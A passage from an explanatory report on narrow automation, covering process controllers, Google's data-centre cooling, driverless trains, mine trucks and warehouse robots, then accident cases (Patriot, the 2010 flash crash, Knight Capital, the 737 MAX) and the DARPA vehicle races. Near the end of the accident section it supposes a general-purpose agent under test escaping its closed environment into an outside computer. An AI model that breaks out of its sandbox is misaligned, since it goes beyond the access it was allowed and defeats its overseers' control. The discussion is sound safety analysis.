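| Other named industries | 143 |
| Unclassified | 1,601 |

Refining made up 67% of the applications that vendors could classify. The counts are rough because each vendor used its own definition of an application. One might be a controller for an entire chemical plant, with hundreds of variables, or an engine controller that a carmaker had copied into thousands of cars. The survey also left out systems that companies had built for themselves.

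More recent figures are less complete. An engineer interviewed in Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* estimated that about 60% of applications were in refineries and petrochemicals, so the technique had spread to other industries but was still used mostly where it began.

### Controllers that learn

Learned models entered process control well before the current wave of AI. In the 1999 survey, one vendor reported 43 applications of a controller based on neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. As a safeguard, another vendor's product continuously estimated how far it could rely on its neural network, and gradually switched from the network to a simpler linear model when conditions moved outside the training data.

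The best-known recent example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. Other networks forecast the temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. Google (2016) reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, which reduced the centre's overhead (all energy not used for computing) by 15%. The saving is a smaller share of total consumption. If the computers used 100 units of energy and the overhead was 12, for example, a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the total.

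At first people carried out the recommendations, but Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that this took operators too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was by then controlling the cooling directly, with operators supervising it. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, forecast the energy use of different combinations of actions and chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the actions, according to ITWeb. ITOps Times counted eight separate safety mechanisms.

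This is much the same cycle as MPC, with a neural network in place of the model engineers would have built from plant tests. The savings were 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. These are lower than the 40% reported in 2016, but that doesn't show that direct control worked less well, because the baselines may differ. In both cases, Google was reporting on its own system.

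Control errors can do more harm in a chemical plant than in a cooling system. In early 2022 the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a controller run a distillation column for 35 days using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. Neither PID nor more advanced conventional methods had been able to control the column, so operators had been adjusting its valves by hand. The controller kept the product within specification while making the most of waste heat. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such controllers were operating in a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

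The column was unusually hard to control, but the plant already had sensors, remotely operated valves and conventional safety systems. The learned controller took over a task that people had still been doing, but it was as narrow as the PID loops around it.

### Trains on closed tracks

Railways are easy to automate because a train needs no steering and the operator can control what enters the track. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless urban line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, with about 1,000 kilometres of track in total.

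On a typical driverless metro, the signalling system tracks every train and sends each one the point that it must not pass. A computer on board then calculates the highest safe speed:

v = √(2 × braking rate × distance to that point)

A train that can brake at 1 metre per second squared may travel at up to 80 km/h when it is 250 metres from the point where it must stop, but at only 16 km/h when it is 10 metres away. Calculating this limit requires no camera and no judgement about whether a shape on the line is a person. Tunnels and fences keep people off the track, and many lines have platform-edge doors that open only when a train has stopped.

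In July 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto ran its first driverless delivery of iron ore, over 280 kilometres in Western Australia. Its ore trains are about 2.4 kilometres long, and staff monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Such trains are so heavy, and take so long to stop, that a driver watching the track never added much protection. If a loaded train slows by 0.2 metres per second every second, it needs a kilometre to stop from 72 km/h. A driver who saw a car on the track 300 metres ahead could sound the horn but could not avoid hitting it. Safety already depended on signals and on keeping the line clear, so removing the driver changed less than it appears to. The exceptions are public level crossings, where other people still cross the track. Rio Tinto upgraded these and fitted them with cameras.

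### Driverless trucks in mines

Mine trucks have to steer along roads that change as the digging moves. Komatsu, a Japanese heavy machinery maker, began selling the first commercial system for driverless mine trucks in 2008. In April 2026 it put its 1,000th very large autonomous truck into service, at a gold mine in Nevada. Komatsu (2026) says its customers have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes with the system, which would be about 40 million loads at that truck's capacity of 290 tonnes.

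In a typical system, a central computer holds a map of the roads and assigns routes, and each truck finds its position by satellite. Vehicles with human drivers carry transmitters that send their positions to the computer too. Radar or laser sensors on the trucks detect obstacles, and the trucks usually respond by slowing down or stopping. This works in a mine because a worker can drive out and look, but a driverless car that stopped for every unexplained object on a public road would soon block traffic. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, says surface mines also offer predictable roads, reliable satellite signals and plenty of space. Rules are part of the preparation too. Western Australia introduced one of the world's first codes of practice for autonomous mining, according to the trade publication Mining Technology.

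The number of autonomous haul trucks has grown quickly, mostly in China. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, gives 2,080 worldwide in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later. For July 2026, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684, including some that are equipped for autonomy but may still have drivers. This count already exceeds a forecast, repeated by Singh, of close to 5,000 by 2030. China had 562 of the trucks in 2024, 2,090 in 2025 and 3,843 in 2026. The number outside China rose from 1,518 to 1,742 and then to 1,841, an increase of about 6% in the last year.

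The trucks are also concentrated in large fleets. Mining Technology reports that ten of almost 300 mines hold 30% of the world's autonomous and remotely operated mining equipment, and that one Chinese coal mine has 420 driverless trucks. According to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026), the Chinese supplier CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 sites, an average of nearly 60 per site.

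Fixed costs probably explain much of this. Suppose preparing a mine costs $20 million and each driverless truck saves $500,000 a year. Ten trucks would recover the cost in four years, and 100 would recover it in less than five months. The trucks don't have to be new. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

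The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on use. Singh cites a simulation of an open-pit mine that estimated the probability of a collision during a morning shift at 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet. The result depends on an assumption about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, and no field data confirm it. Intersections were the most dangerous places in the simulation, and a central computer that controls every truck should help most there.

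### Factories and warehouses

Factories had about five million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to *The people behind feedback and machines*. Most repeat programmed movements, often inside a cage, and rely on a conveyor or clamp to bring each part to the same spot. In the 1960s, changing to a new car model essentially meant rebuilding the cabinets of electrical relays that controlled the machines. General Motors asked for something better in 1968, which led to the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that runs one program. Engineers could then change the program instead of the wiring. The hardware was general-purpose, but each controller still did one job at a time.

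Warehouse robots usually move on a floor that has been cleared for them. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 and announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025. In the original Kiva design, robots follow a grid of printed markers on the floor and carry whole shelves to workers at the edge. Each robot uses the markers to locate itself, central software keeps the robots apart, and a fence keeps people out. Staff who have to enter can wear a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down or stop. The workers pick single items out of the mixed shelves, which is the part of the job that needs sight and dexterity.

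### How much of the autonomy is in the site

The four questions have fairly similar answers across these systems:

| System | Decides unaided | What people prepared | Number in use | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC in a refinery | Targets for PID loops | Sensors, plant tests, limits | Over 4,600 in all industries (1999) | PID loops, then operators |
| Google's cooling system | Cooling settings | Sensors, safety limits | Several data centres (2018) | Local controls, then operators |
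| Driverless metro | Speed and stopping | Closed track, signals, platform doors | 64 lines (2018) | Control room and station staff |
| Mine truck | Steering, speed and stopping | Mapped roads, transmitters, entry rules | Up to 5,684 (July 2026) | The truck stops and staff attend |
| Amazon warehouse robot | Movement along assigned routes | Marked floor, standard shelves, fence | Over a million (2025) | The robot stops and staff attend |

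Imagining a machine at a different site helps separate its contribution from the site's. A Kiva robot in a supermarket would have no markers to follow, and a metro train's computer would be useless on a line with no signals. A mine truck could still steer and detect obstacles on an ordinary road, but it would lose its map and the positions of other vehicles. By contrast, the same PID controller works in a brewery or a power station once someone has retuned it, but only if the plant has a sensor and a valve for it to use.

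Fences and signals mainly reduce the need for perception and for predicting other people's behaviour. A human driver has to notice a pedestrian and guess whether she will step into the road, whereas metro platform doors keep people off the track, so this is rarely necessary. The system still has to control the machinery, for example by holding a distillation column steady or stopping a train at the right spot. These tasks are difficult, and machines often do them better than people.

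This record gives some support to the claim that narrow systems can supply most of what people want from AI. Narrow machines do a great deal of useful work without anyone approving each action, as automatic landing systems do with the help of radio beams. However, nearly all of this work happens where one organisation owns the site, can exclude or equip everyone who enters, and has enough traffic to pay for the preparation. City streets have enough traffic, but nobody can require every pedestrian to carry a transmitter.

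## Accidents with narrow automation, 1983 to 2026

Most automatic machinery in refineries, mines and cockpits relies on a person to step in when it fails. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that person is often a poor safeguard. Her argument bears on the second premise of narrow-by-design safety, that the failures of narrow systems stay within bounds. "Within bounds" could mean that the harm is small, or that the harm, however large, happens only in ways engineers could have listed in advance.

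### Why the human fallback fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The argument goes like this:

1. The designer can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which includes the hard parts.
2. Two duties remain: watching the automatic system, and taking over when it goes wrong.
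3. Watching doesn't work well. Even a motivated person cannot attend to a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer also decides faster than a person and uses more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.
4. Taking over requires practice, which automation removes. An operator who once moved a plant smoothly to a new setting may now overcorrect and make it swing around the target.
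5. It also requires a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this.
6. The operator usually has to take over because something is already wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal just when the operator has less.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present, much like the paper mill operators Richardson described. By her argument, this made some sense because it kept them in practice.

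Her remedies depended on how fast a failure develops and whether stopping is safe. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Simulators help with slower failures, but they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

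The paper is mostly reasoning, backed by studies of attention and process control, and it gives no accident rates. It does predict a pattern in which someone is formally in charge but has too little time, information or practice to prevent the accident.

### Patriot missiles, 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members.

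The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this happened. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, were very broad because they were based on many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards its base. It did not answer the signal because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Allied aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's crew also had a poor picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

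The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but covered false alarms only briefly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

In a second incident, Patriot took an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because it had engaged all nine of the enemy missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and at least eight of those attempts had worked. But allied aircraft had made about 41,000 flights. If each of the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed every flight, there were

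60 × 41,000 ≈ 2.5 million

chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Two mistakes in 2.5 million is an error rate below one in a million. The real number of chances was lower, since no unit could see the whole region, but the Board also put it in the millions. An error rate that would be excellent in most machines was therefore still high enough to kill three allied airmen.

Nothing stopped either engagement in time. The Board found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, along with new software, displays and training. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the software, displays and training matter more, because an operator with one minute and a misleading symbol on the screen can do little with extra control.

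### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by two American market regulators, which gives the program's rule. In effect it was

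contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

with no limit on price or time. A thermostat's feedback shrinks an error, but this rule could make one grow. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second period these firms traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Suppose trading of this kind raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000. The selling program would increase its own sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, although nobody new wanted to buy.

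The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's software detected that the next trades would move the price too far and halted trading for five seconds. People and programs could still place or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

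Many individual shares kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered automatic sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues then examined the trading records account by account and found that the high-speed traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. The short-term traders who usually stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the crash did not require any of these programs to malfunction. Whatever started it, the fall spread through the reactions of many separate programs. Analysts still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash, and in 2015 the US Department of Justice accused a London trader, Navinder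 Sarao, of manipulating the same market by placing large sell orders and quickly cancelling them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years:

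1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
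4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server. It started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, so it would have to buy those shares later. It lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading in them.

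People had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the final positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg too. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode.

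### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This made the aircraft feel enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need new simulator training. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

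On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees wrong, and on the next flight the aircraft's MCAS software kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew used two switches to cut the power MCAS needed to move the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention the switches. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

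Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so general inexperience is a weak explanation. They had no practice with this fault, and Boeing had not told them MCAS existed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react correctly within about three seconds. On the flight that landed safely, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

Boeing also underestimated what MCAS could do. In its simulator tests of an unwanted activation, the stabiliser moved by 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", a grade that did not require the fault tree analysis engineers had long used for automatic landing. That analysis would probably have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor. Indonesian investigators listed that dependence among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's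 *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

Only the worldwide grounding of the aircraft after the second crash ended the danger. By then there were about 350 of them, as DW reported, and all had the same weakness. According to KSL's *US House report*, the American regulator required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could fly again. Software cannot tell which of two readings is wrong, but it can detect that they disagree and stop acting, which is enough for a function the aircraft can fly without.

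### Sorting the causes

Four kinds of cause recur in these accidents:

| Case | Bad input trusted | Conditions the design did not suit | Interaction between systems | People too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | No reply to the identification signal | Few missiles, many friendly aircraft | Broad criteria met a hidden fault in the aircraft | One minute to decide |
| Flash crash | Volume used as a guide to how much to sell | Volatile market with few buyers | The main cause | An automatic pause acted first |
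| Knight | A reused setting | Old code in a router that had since changed | Minor | 45 minutes, and one fix made it worse |
| 737 MAX | One faulty sensor | Repeated activation at low speed | Minor | Minutes, with no knowledge of MCAS |

Bad input is the easiest of these to deal with, because engineers can add a second sensor or compare the orders leaving a router with those that entered it. Unsuitable conditions are harder to detect. A Patriot battery, for example, did not measure how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Interaction between programs is harder still, because nobody owns all the programs in a market or can test them together.

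Bainbridge's pattern fits three of the cases closely. In the flash crash, the most effective safeguard was another narrow machine, which acted within seconds under a rule people had set beforehand. Knight had no such automatic stop, and its staff took 45 minutes to halt the trading. These two cases favour automatic limits over human vigilance wherever a pause is harmless, as in a market or a paper mill, but aircraft in flight need a different remedy.

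These are notorious cases, so they show how bad such failures can be but not how often they happen. Autopilots and automatic controls may well have prevented more deaths than they caused.

### Which bound held

If "within bounds" means the harm is small, the premise is false. MCAS controlled one moving part, and its failures led to 346 deaths. The selling program could trade only one kind of contract, yet the disruption spread across the American stock market.

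The premise fits these accidents better if it is about the route by which harm occurs. Patriot fired interceptors, Knight's router sent orders, the selling program sold futures and MCAS moved the stabiliser. Designers had built each system to take exactly that action, and it caused harm by taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong amount. None gained an ability during the accident or acted outside the channels people had connected it to. When the crew bound for Jakarta cut the power to the stabiliser, MCAS had no other way to push the nose down and could not look for one.

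Engineers could therefore have asked, for each output, what would happen if it went wrong repeatedly at the worst moment. Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activations of MCAS, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would correct each in turn. A short list of possible failures makes a good safety analysis feasible, but people can still get the analysis wrong. The flash crash is a harder case, because the selling program's owner could have listed everything the program did without foreseeing how other traders' programs would respond.

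A general-purpose agent that can write and run its own programs might cross the kind of boundary that held in all four accidents. For example, an agent being tested in a closed environment might find a way into a computer outside it. The harm might be far smaller than that of the 737 MAX crashes, but a list of the agent's intended connections would not have predicted it, because the agent would have used a route that nobody meant to provide.

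The record supports calling harm from narrow systems "bounded" only in the sense that it can happen in limited ways. A narrow system that controls equipment does its direct harm through the outputs people gave it, so a driverless taxi can hit only what is on or near the road. Disconnecting those outputs stops the system. How much harm it does before then depends on what it controls, how many copies are running and how quickly someone can disconnect it. The limit does not apply to narrow models that could help someone make a weapon, because a person can use their output anywhere.

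## The DARPA vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

Driverless trains and mine trucks work on sites whose owners can keep other people out. The US armed forces wanted driverless vehicles for unprepared ground. In its defence act for 2001, Congress set a goal of having a third of the forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

DARPA, the Pentagon's long-term research agency, doubted that existing research would produce the self-driving vehicles it wanted. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), only a few groups worked on such vehicles, and their prototypes often moved very slowly because the software needed so much computation. Researchers kept taking on harder planning problems and expected faster computers to speed up the vehicles later. DARPA wanted vehicles that could drive at 15 to 20 mph right away. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself across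 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in the shortest time, as long as that time was under 10 hours.

Expectations were low. Some driverless vehicles were already on sale, but the examples in Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) were robotic lawn mowers and farm tractors. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) quotes a magazine article that said, "Most bots can barely get across a lab floor".

### Seven miles in 2004

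On 13 March 2004, 13 vehicles attempted the course, after two of the 15 finalists withdrew. Four did not get out of the starting area. One locked its brakes, one drove in a circle and two hit walls. Five more stopped within a mile and a half, including one that flipped over at its first right-angle turn. The best four covered between 5.2 and 7.4 miles, and nobody won the prize.

Sandstorm, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, went furthest and had the most human help. DARPA released the route only shortly before the start, and Scientific American described 14 "route editors" at workstations who checked every metre of it against satellite images and maps to set Sandstorm's speed and direction. This planning was not enough once the vehicle's sensors failed. According to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), Sandstorm broke off its front fender, lost the sensors there, and had to steer by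 satellite position alone. It veered off the road and got stuck on a rock, and rubber torn from its spinning tyres caught fire. Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come* puts the error that ended the run, on a switchback, at six inches.

DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said afterwards that it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", because the aim was to attract people to the field. He had reason to play down the result, but DARPA did double the prize and schedule another race, which is consistent with his account.

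### Five finishers in 2005

On 8 October 2005, 23 finalists set out on a new desert course of about 132 miles. All but one beat the best distance of 2004, and five covered the whole course, four of them within the 10-hour limit. The fifth, a huge truck called TerraMax, stopped at sunset on DARPA's orders, idled overnight, and finished the next day.

The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford University team had fitted with lasers, a camera and computers. It finished in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the car's software in detail.

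Stanley estimated its location, speed and tilt a hundred times a second by combining satellite positions with readings from motion sensors and its wheels. If it lost the satellite signal, it slowed to 10 mph and could carry on for up to two minutes by tracking its wheels and heading.

Stanley had five lasers on its roof, pointed down at the road ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and looked for nearby points at different heights, since a sudden step usually means a rock or a bank. But a small error in the car's estimated tilt produced steps that did not exist. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree shifts a point up or down by about 26 centimetres, and the software treated a step of 15 centimetres as an obstacle. It marked 12.6% of ground known to be drivable as blocked, enough to force Stanley off the road.

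The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between two laser readings, because the tilt estimate drifted. The software therefore stopped taking each step at face value and marked an obstacle only if

P(real height difference > height threshold) > confidence threshold

where the uncertainty about the height difference grew with the time between the readings. Suppose two points appear to differ by 20 centimetres. If the readings are so close together that drift is typically 1 centimetre, a real step of more than 15 centimetres is almost certain. If drift is typically 10 centimetres, the probability is only about 69%.

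The software tuned the thresholds and the drift using data from a human driver who drove only over clear ground. It counted every grid cell the car crossed as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted one value at a time and kept the changes that improved the match. On separate test data, false obstacles fell from 12.6% of the drivable area to 0.002%. The share of off-road ground marked as blocked barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the improvement didn't come from simply reporting fewer obstacles everywhere.

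The lasers could detect obstacles reliably only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for 25 mph. The team thought it needed 35 mph to finish in time, and at that speed a car covers 22 metres in 1.4 seconds. A camera could see further, but the colour of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of "road" would work.

Stanley used its lasers to train its camera software as it drove. The software took a patch of ground that the lasers had just found drivable, recorded its colours in the camera image, and searched the rest of the image for similar colours connected to that patch. This often extended the view to 70 metres. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, the software adapted in less than a second. But it classed the grass as undrivable until Stanley reached it, so Stanley did not use the camera to steer. If the software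 found no clear road for 40 metres ahead, Stanley only slowed to 25 mph, where the lasers were enough. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later, possibly in second place.

Stanley also slowed down for slopes and rough ground. The shock from a bump rises roughly in proportion to speed, so if a rut at 30 mph gave a shock 1.5 times the permitted maximum, the software would cut the speed to 20 mph and then raise it gradually. This came too late for the first rut but helped with later ones, since ruts tend to come in groups. The team set the permitted shock and how quickly the car sped up again by recording how a person drove over similar ground.

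**Steering.** Ten times a second, the software compared possible paths, each a little to the left or right of a line computed before the race. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left the permitted corridor or strayed from the middle of the road, where there are fewest rocks. A feedback rule then kept the car on the chosen path:

steering angle = angle between car and path + arctan(k × distance from path / speed)

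With k = 1 per second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and 1 metre off its path turns its wheels about 6 degrees towards the path, in addition to any turn needed to line up with it. At 5 metres per second, the correction is about 11 degrees. The rule does the same job as the autopilot formula for steering towards a runway.

Learning from data made Stanley much better at perception, but only at recognising obstacles and road. The software couldn't tell tall grass from rocks, and the team wrote its overall structure by hand.

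### How the organisers narrowed the task

Two hours before the start, each team received a file with 2,935 waypoints, about one every 72 metres. The file also gave a speed limit and corridor width for each stretch, with widths ranging from 3 to 30 metres. The vehicles therefore did not have to plan a route. DARPA's difficulty chart, drawn up for the 2004 race, puts driving on unimproved roads with dense waypoints at the easy end.

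The course was also free of moving traffic. When one robot caught up with another, officials stopped the slower one by radio so that the faster one could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Stanley overtook its main rival this way. For 68% of the course, Stanley drove at a speed computed beforehand from DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the bends.

But following the waypoints blindly would probably not have been enough. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road near the end, the corridor in the file lined up poorly with the real road. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre, and Thrun and colleagues suspected that following the centre line would have ended its run in many places. The file gave the route only to within a few metres, so Stanley needed its own sensors to steer more precisely.

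### Traffic in 2007

DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge, which it held on 3 November 2007 at a disused air force base in Victorville, California. The vehicles drove at up to 30 mph and had to obey California's traffic rules, park, merge, make U-turns and wait their turn at junctions. Of the 89 registered teams, 35 reached the qualifying event and 11 reached the final. The finalists shared the streets with each other and with about 50 cars driven by people.

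Six cars finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, came first, about 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's new car, Junior. Virginia Tech's Odin was third. The cars from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania also finished, but *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) notes that each needed some human intervention.

Two leaders of the MIT team said in Xconomy's *MIT Plans to Win DARPA Robot Car Challenge* that fitting a car with motors and sensors had by then become fairly easy, at least for a team with their resources. The hard part was deciding what to do around other cars.

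Teams again received a good deal of help. A digital map gave them the lanes, stop signs and parking spaces, and they could use an aerial photograph to improve it. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues report in *Junior* that Stanford's team spent three hours adding about 400 points to the map's original 629 lane points. Unlike Stanley, the cars had to choose their own routes between checkpoints and find another way if a road was blocked.

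### Hand-written rules for junctions

At an American junction where every road has a stop sign, drivers go in the order they arrive. Boss handled this with a "state machine", a program that is always in one of a fixed list of situations and has written rules for moving between them. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Draw a box on the map around each stop line, reaching about 3 metres back along the lane.
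2. When a front bumper enters a box, record the time. Boss's own bumper counts like any other.
3. Whoever has the earliest time goes first. If two cars arrive together, give way to the one on the right.
4. When it is Boss's turn, check that the junction is clear and will stay clear long enough to cross.
5. If nobody moves for 10 seconds, assume that the others are not going to, and proceed at no more than 5 mph.

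These rules track whether each box is occupied instead of following individual cars. If the sensors briefly stop detecting a waiting car, its box stays marked as occupied for a short time, so the car keeps its place in the queue. The software does not need to understand what the other driver wants.

Junior had 13 such states, including waiting at a stop sign, crossing a junction, making a U-turn and stopping for "cheaters" who went out of turn. Before entering a junction or merging, it checked "critical zones" on the map. At a stop sign, it waited for cars already in the other zones to leave. When merging, it counted a zone as busy if an approaching car was too close given that car's speed.

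Junior's team had to choose which distances counted as too near. The vehicle was overcautious at the qualifying event, so the team reduced those distances. In the final, Junior turned left across the path of another robot travelling at 20 mph, so closely that officials stopped the other robot. DARPA ruled that Junior had broken no rules, but the team concluded that it had set the distances too low for fast traffic.

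Both cars also had rules for getting unstuck, which allowed more risk the longer a car failed to make progress. Boss used its rules 17 times in the final. Twice, software faults made an empty lane appear permanently blocked, so it turned round and took another route, adding two miles. If stuck long enough, Junior could ignore traffic rules altogether, but it almost never needed even its milder measures. Montemerlo and colleagues attribute this largely to officials pausing the car whenever it faced a traffic jam.

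### The MIT and Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the final, MIT's car, Talos, ran into Cornell's car, Skynet, at walking pace. Both teams had complete logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from each side.

Skynet was trying to turn at a junction beside concrete barriers. Its software drew the lane by joining map points with straight lines, which cut off part of the bend, and the barriers took up much of what remained. Tiny changes in the sensor readings kept making the turn look impossible, so Skynet stopped and started. Then a false obstacle appeared in its map for about two seconds. Skynet treated the road as blocked, reversed towards the stop line and tried again.

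Talos had meanwhile come up behind. A bug had made the lane 3 metres too wide in its map, so it drove past the official car following Skynet instead of queuing. At the junction it steered around Skynet too. Its software did not recognise cars as such, and it treated an object as moving only if its speed was above 3 metres per second, because stationary objects often seemed to creep as Talos moved. Skynet was going about half that speed, so the software classed it as a group of fixed objects, like a barrier, and did not predict where it would go.

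Just as Talos drew alongside, Skynet's path looked clear again and Skynet moved off. It ignored Talos, which was outside the lane Skynet had drawn, and its side sensors could not measure Talos's speed. Talos turned right across Skynet's front to enter the next road, and detected the danger about half a second before impact, too late to stop. The damage was minor, and both cars went on to finish.

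As in the flash crash, much of the trouble came from the interaction between systems. The bug in Talos's map was an ordinary mistake, but Talos's speed threshold for moving objects and Skynet's rule of ignoring cars outside its lane were deliberate choices that had worked for hours. Earlier in the race, a human driver had met Skynet on the wrong side of the road and driven up onto the kerb to get past. There was enough room without doing so, but the driver allowed for the possibility that Skynet would do something odd, and neither robot had a rule for making that kind of allowance.

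Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions and five close calls between robots that day. Officials prevented at least one more collision by stopping a car that was about to merge into another.

### What the races proved

The four questions have these answers:

| Question | 2005 desert race | 2007 Urban Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| What did the vehicle decide unaided? | Its path within a corridor, and when to go slower than planned | Also its route, and when to cross, merge, pass or turn back |
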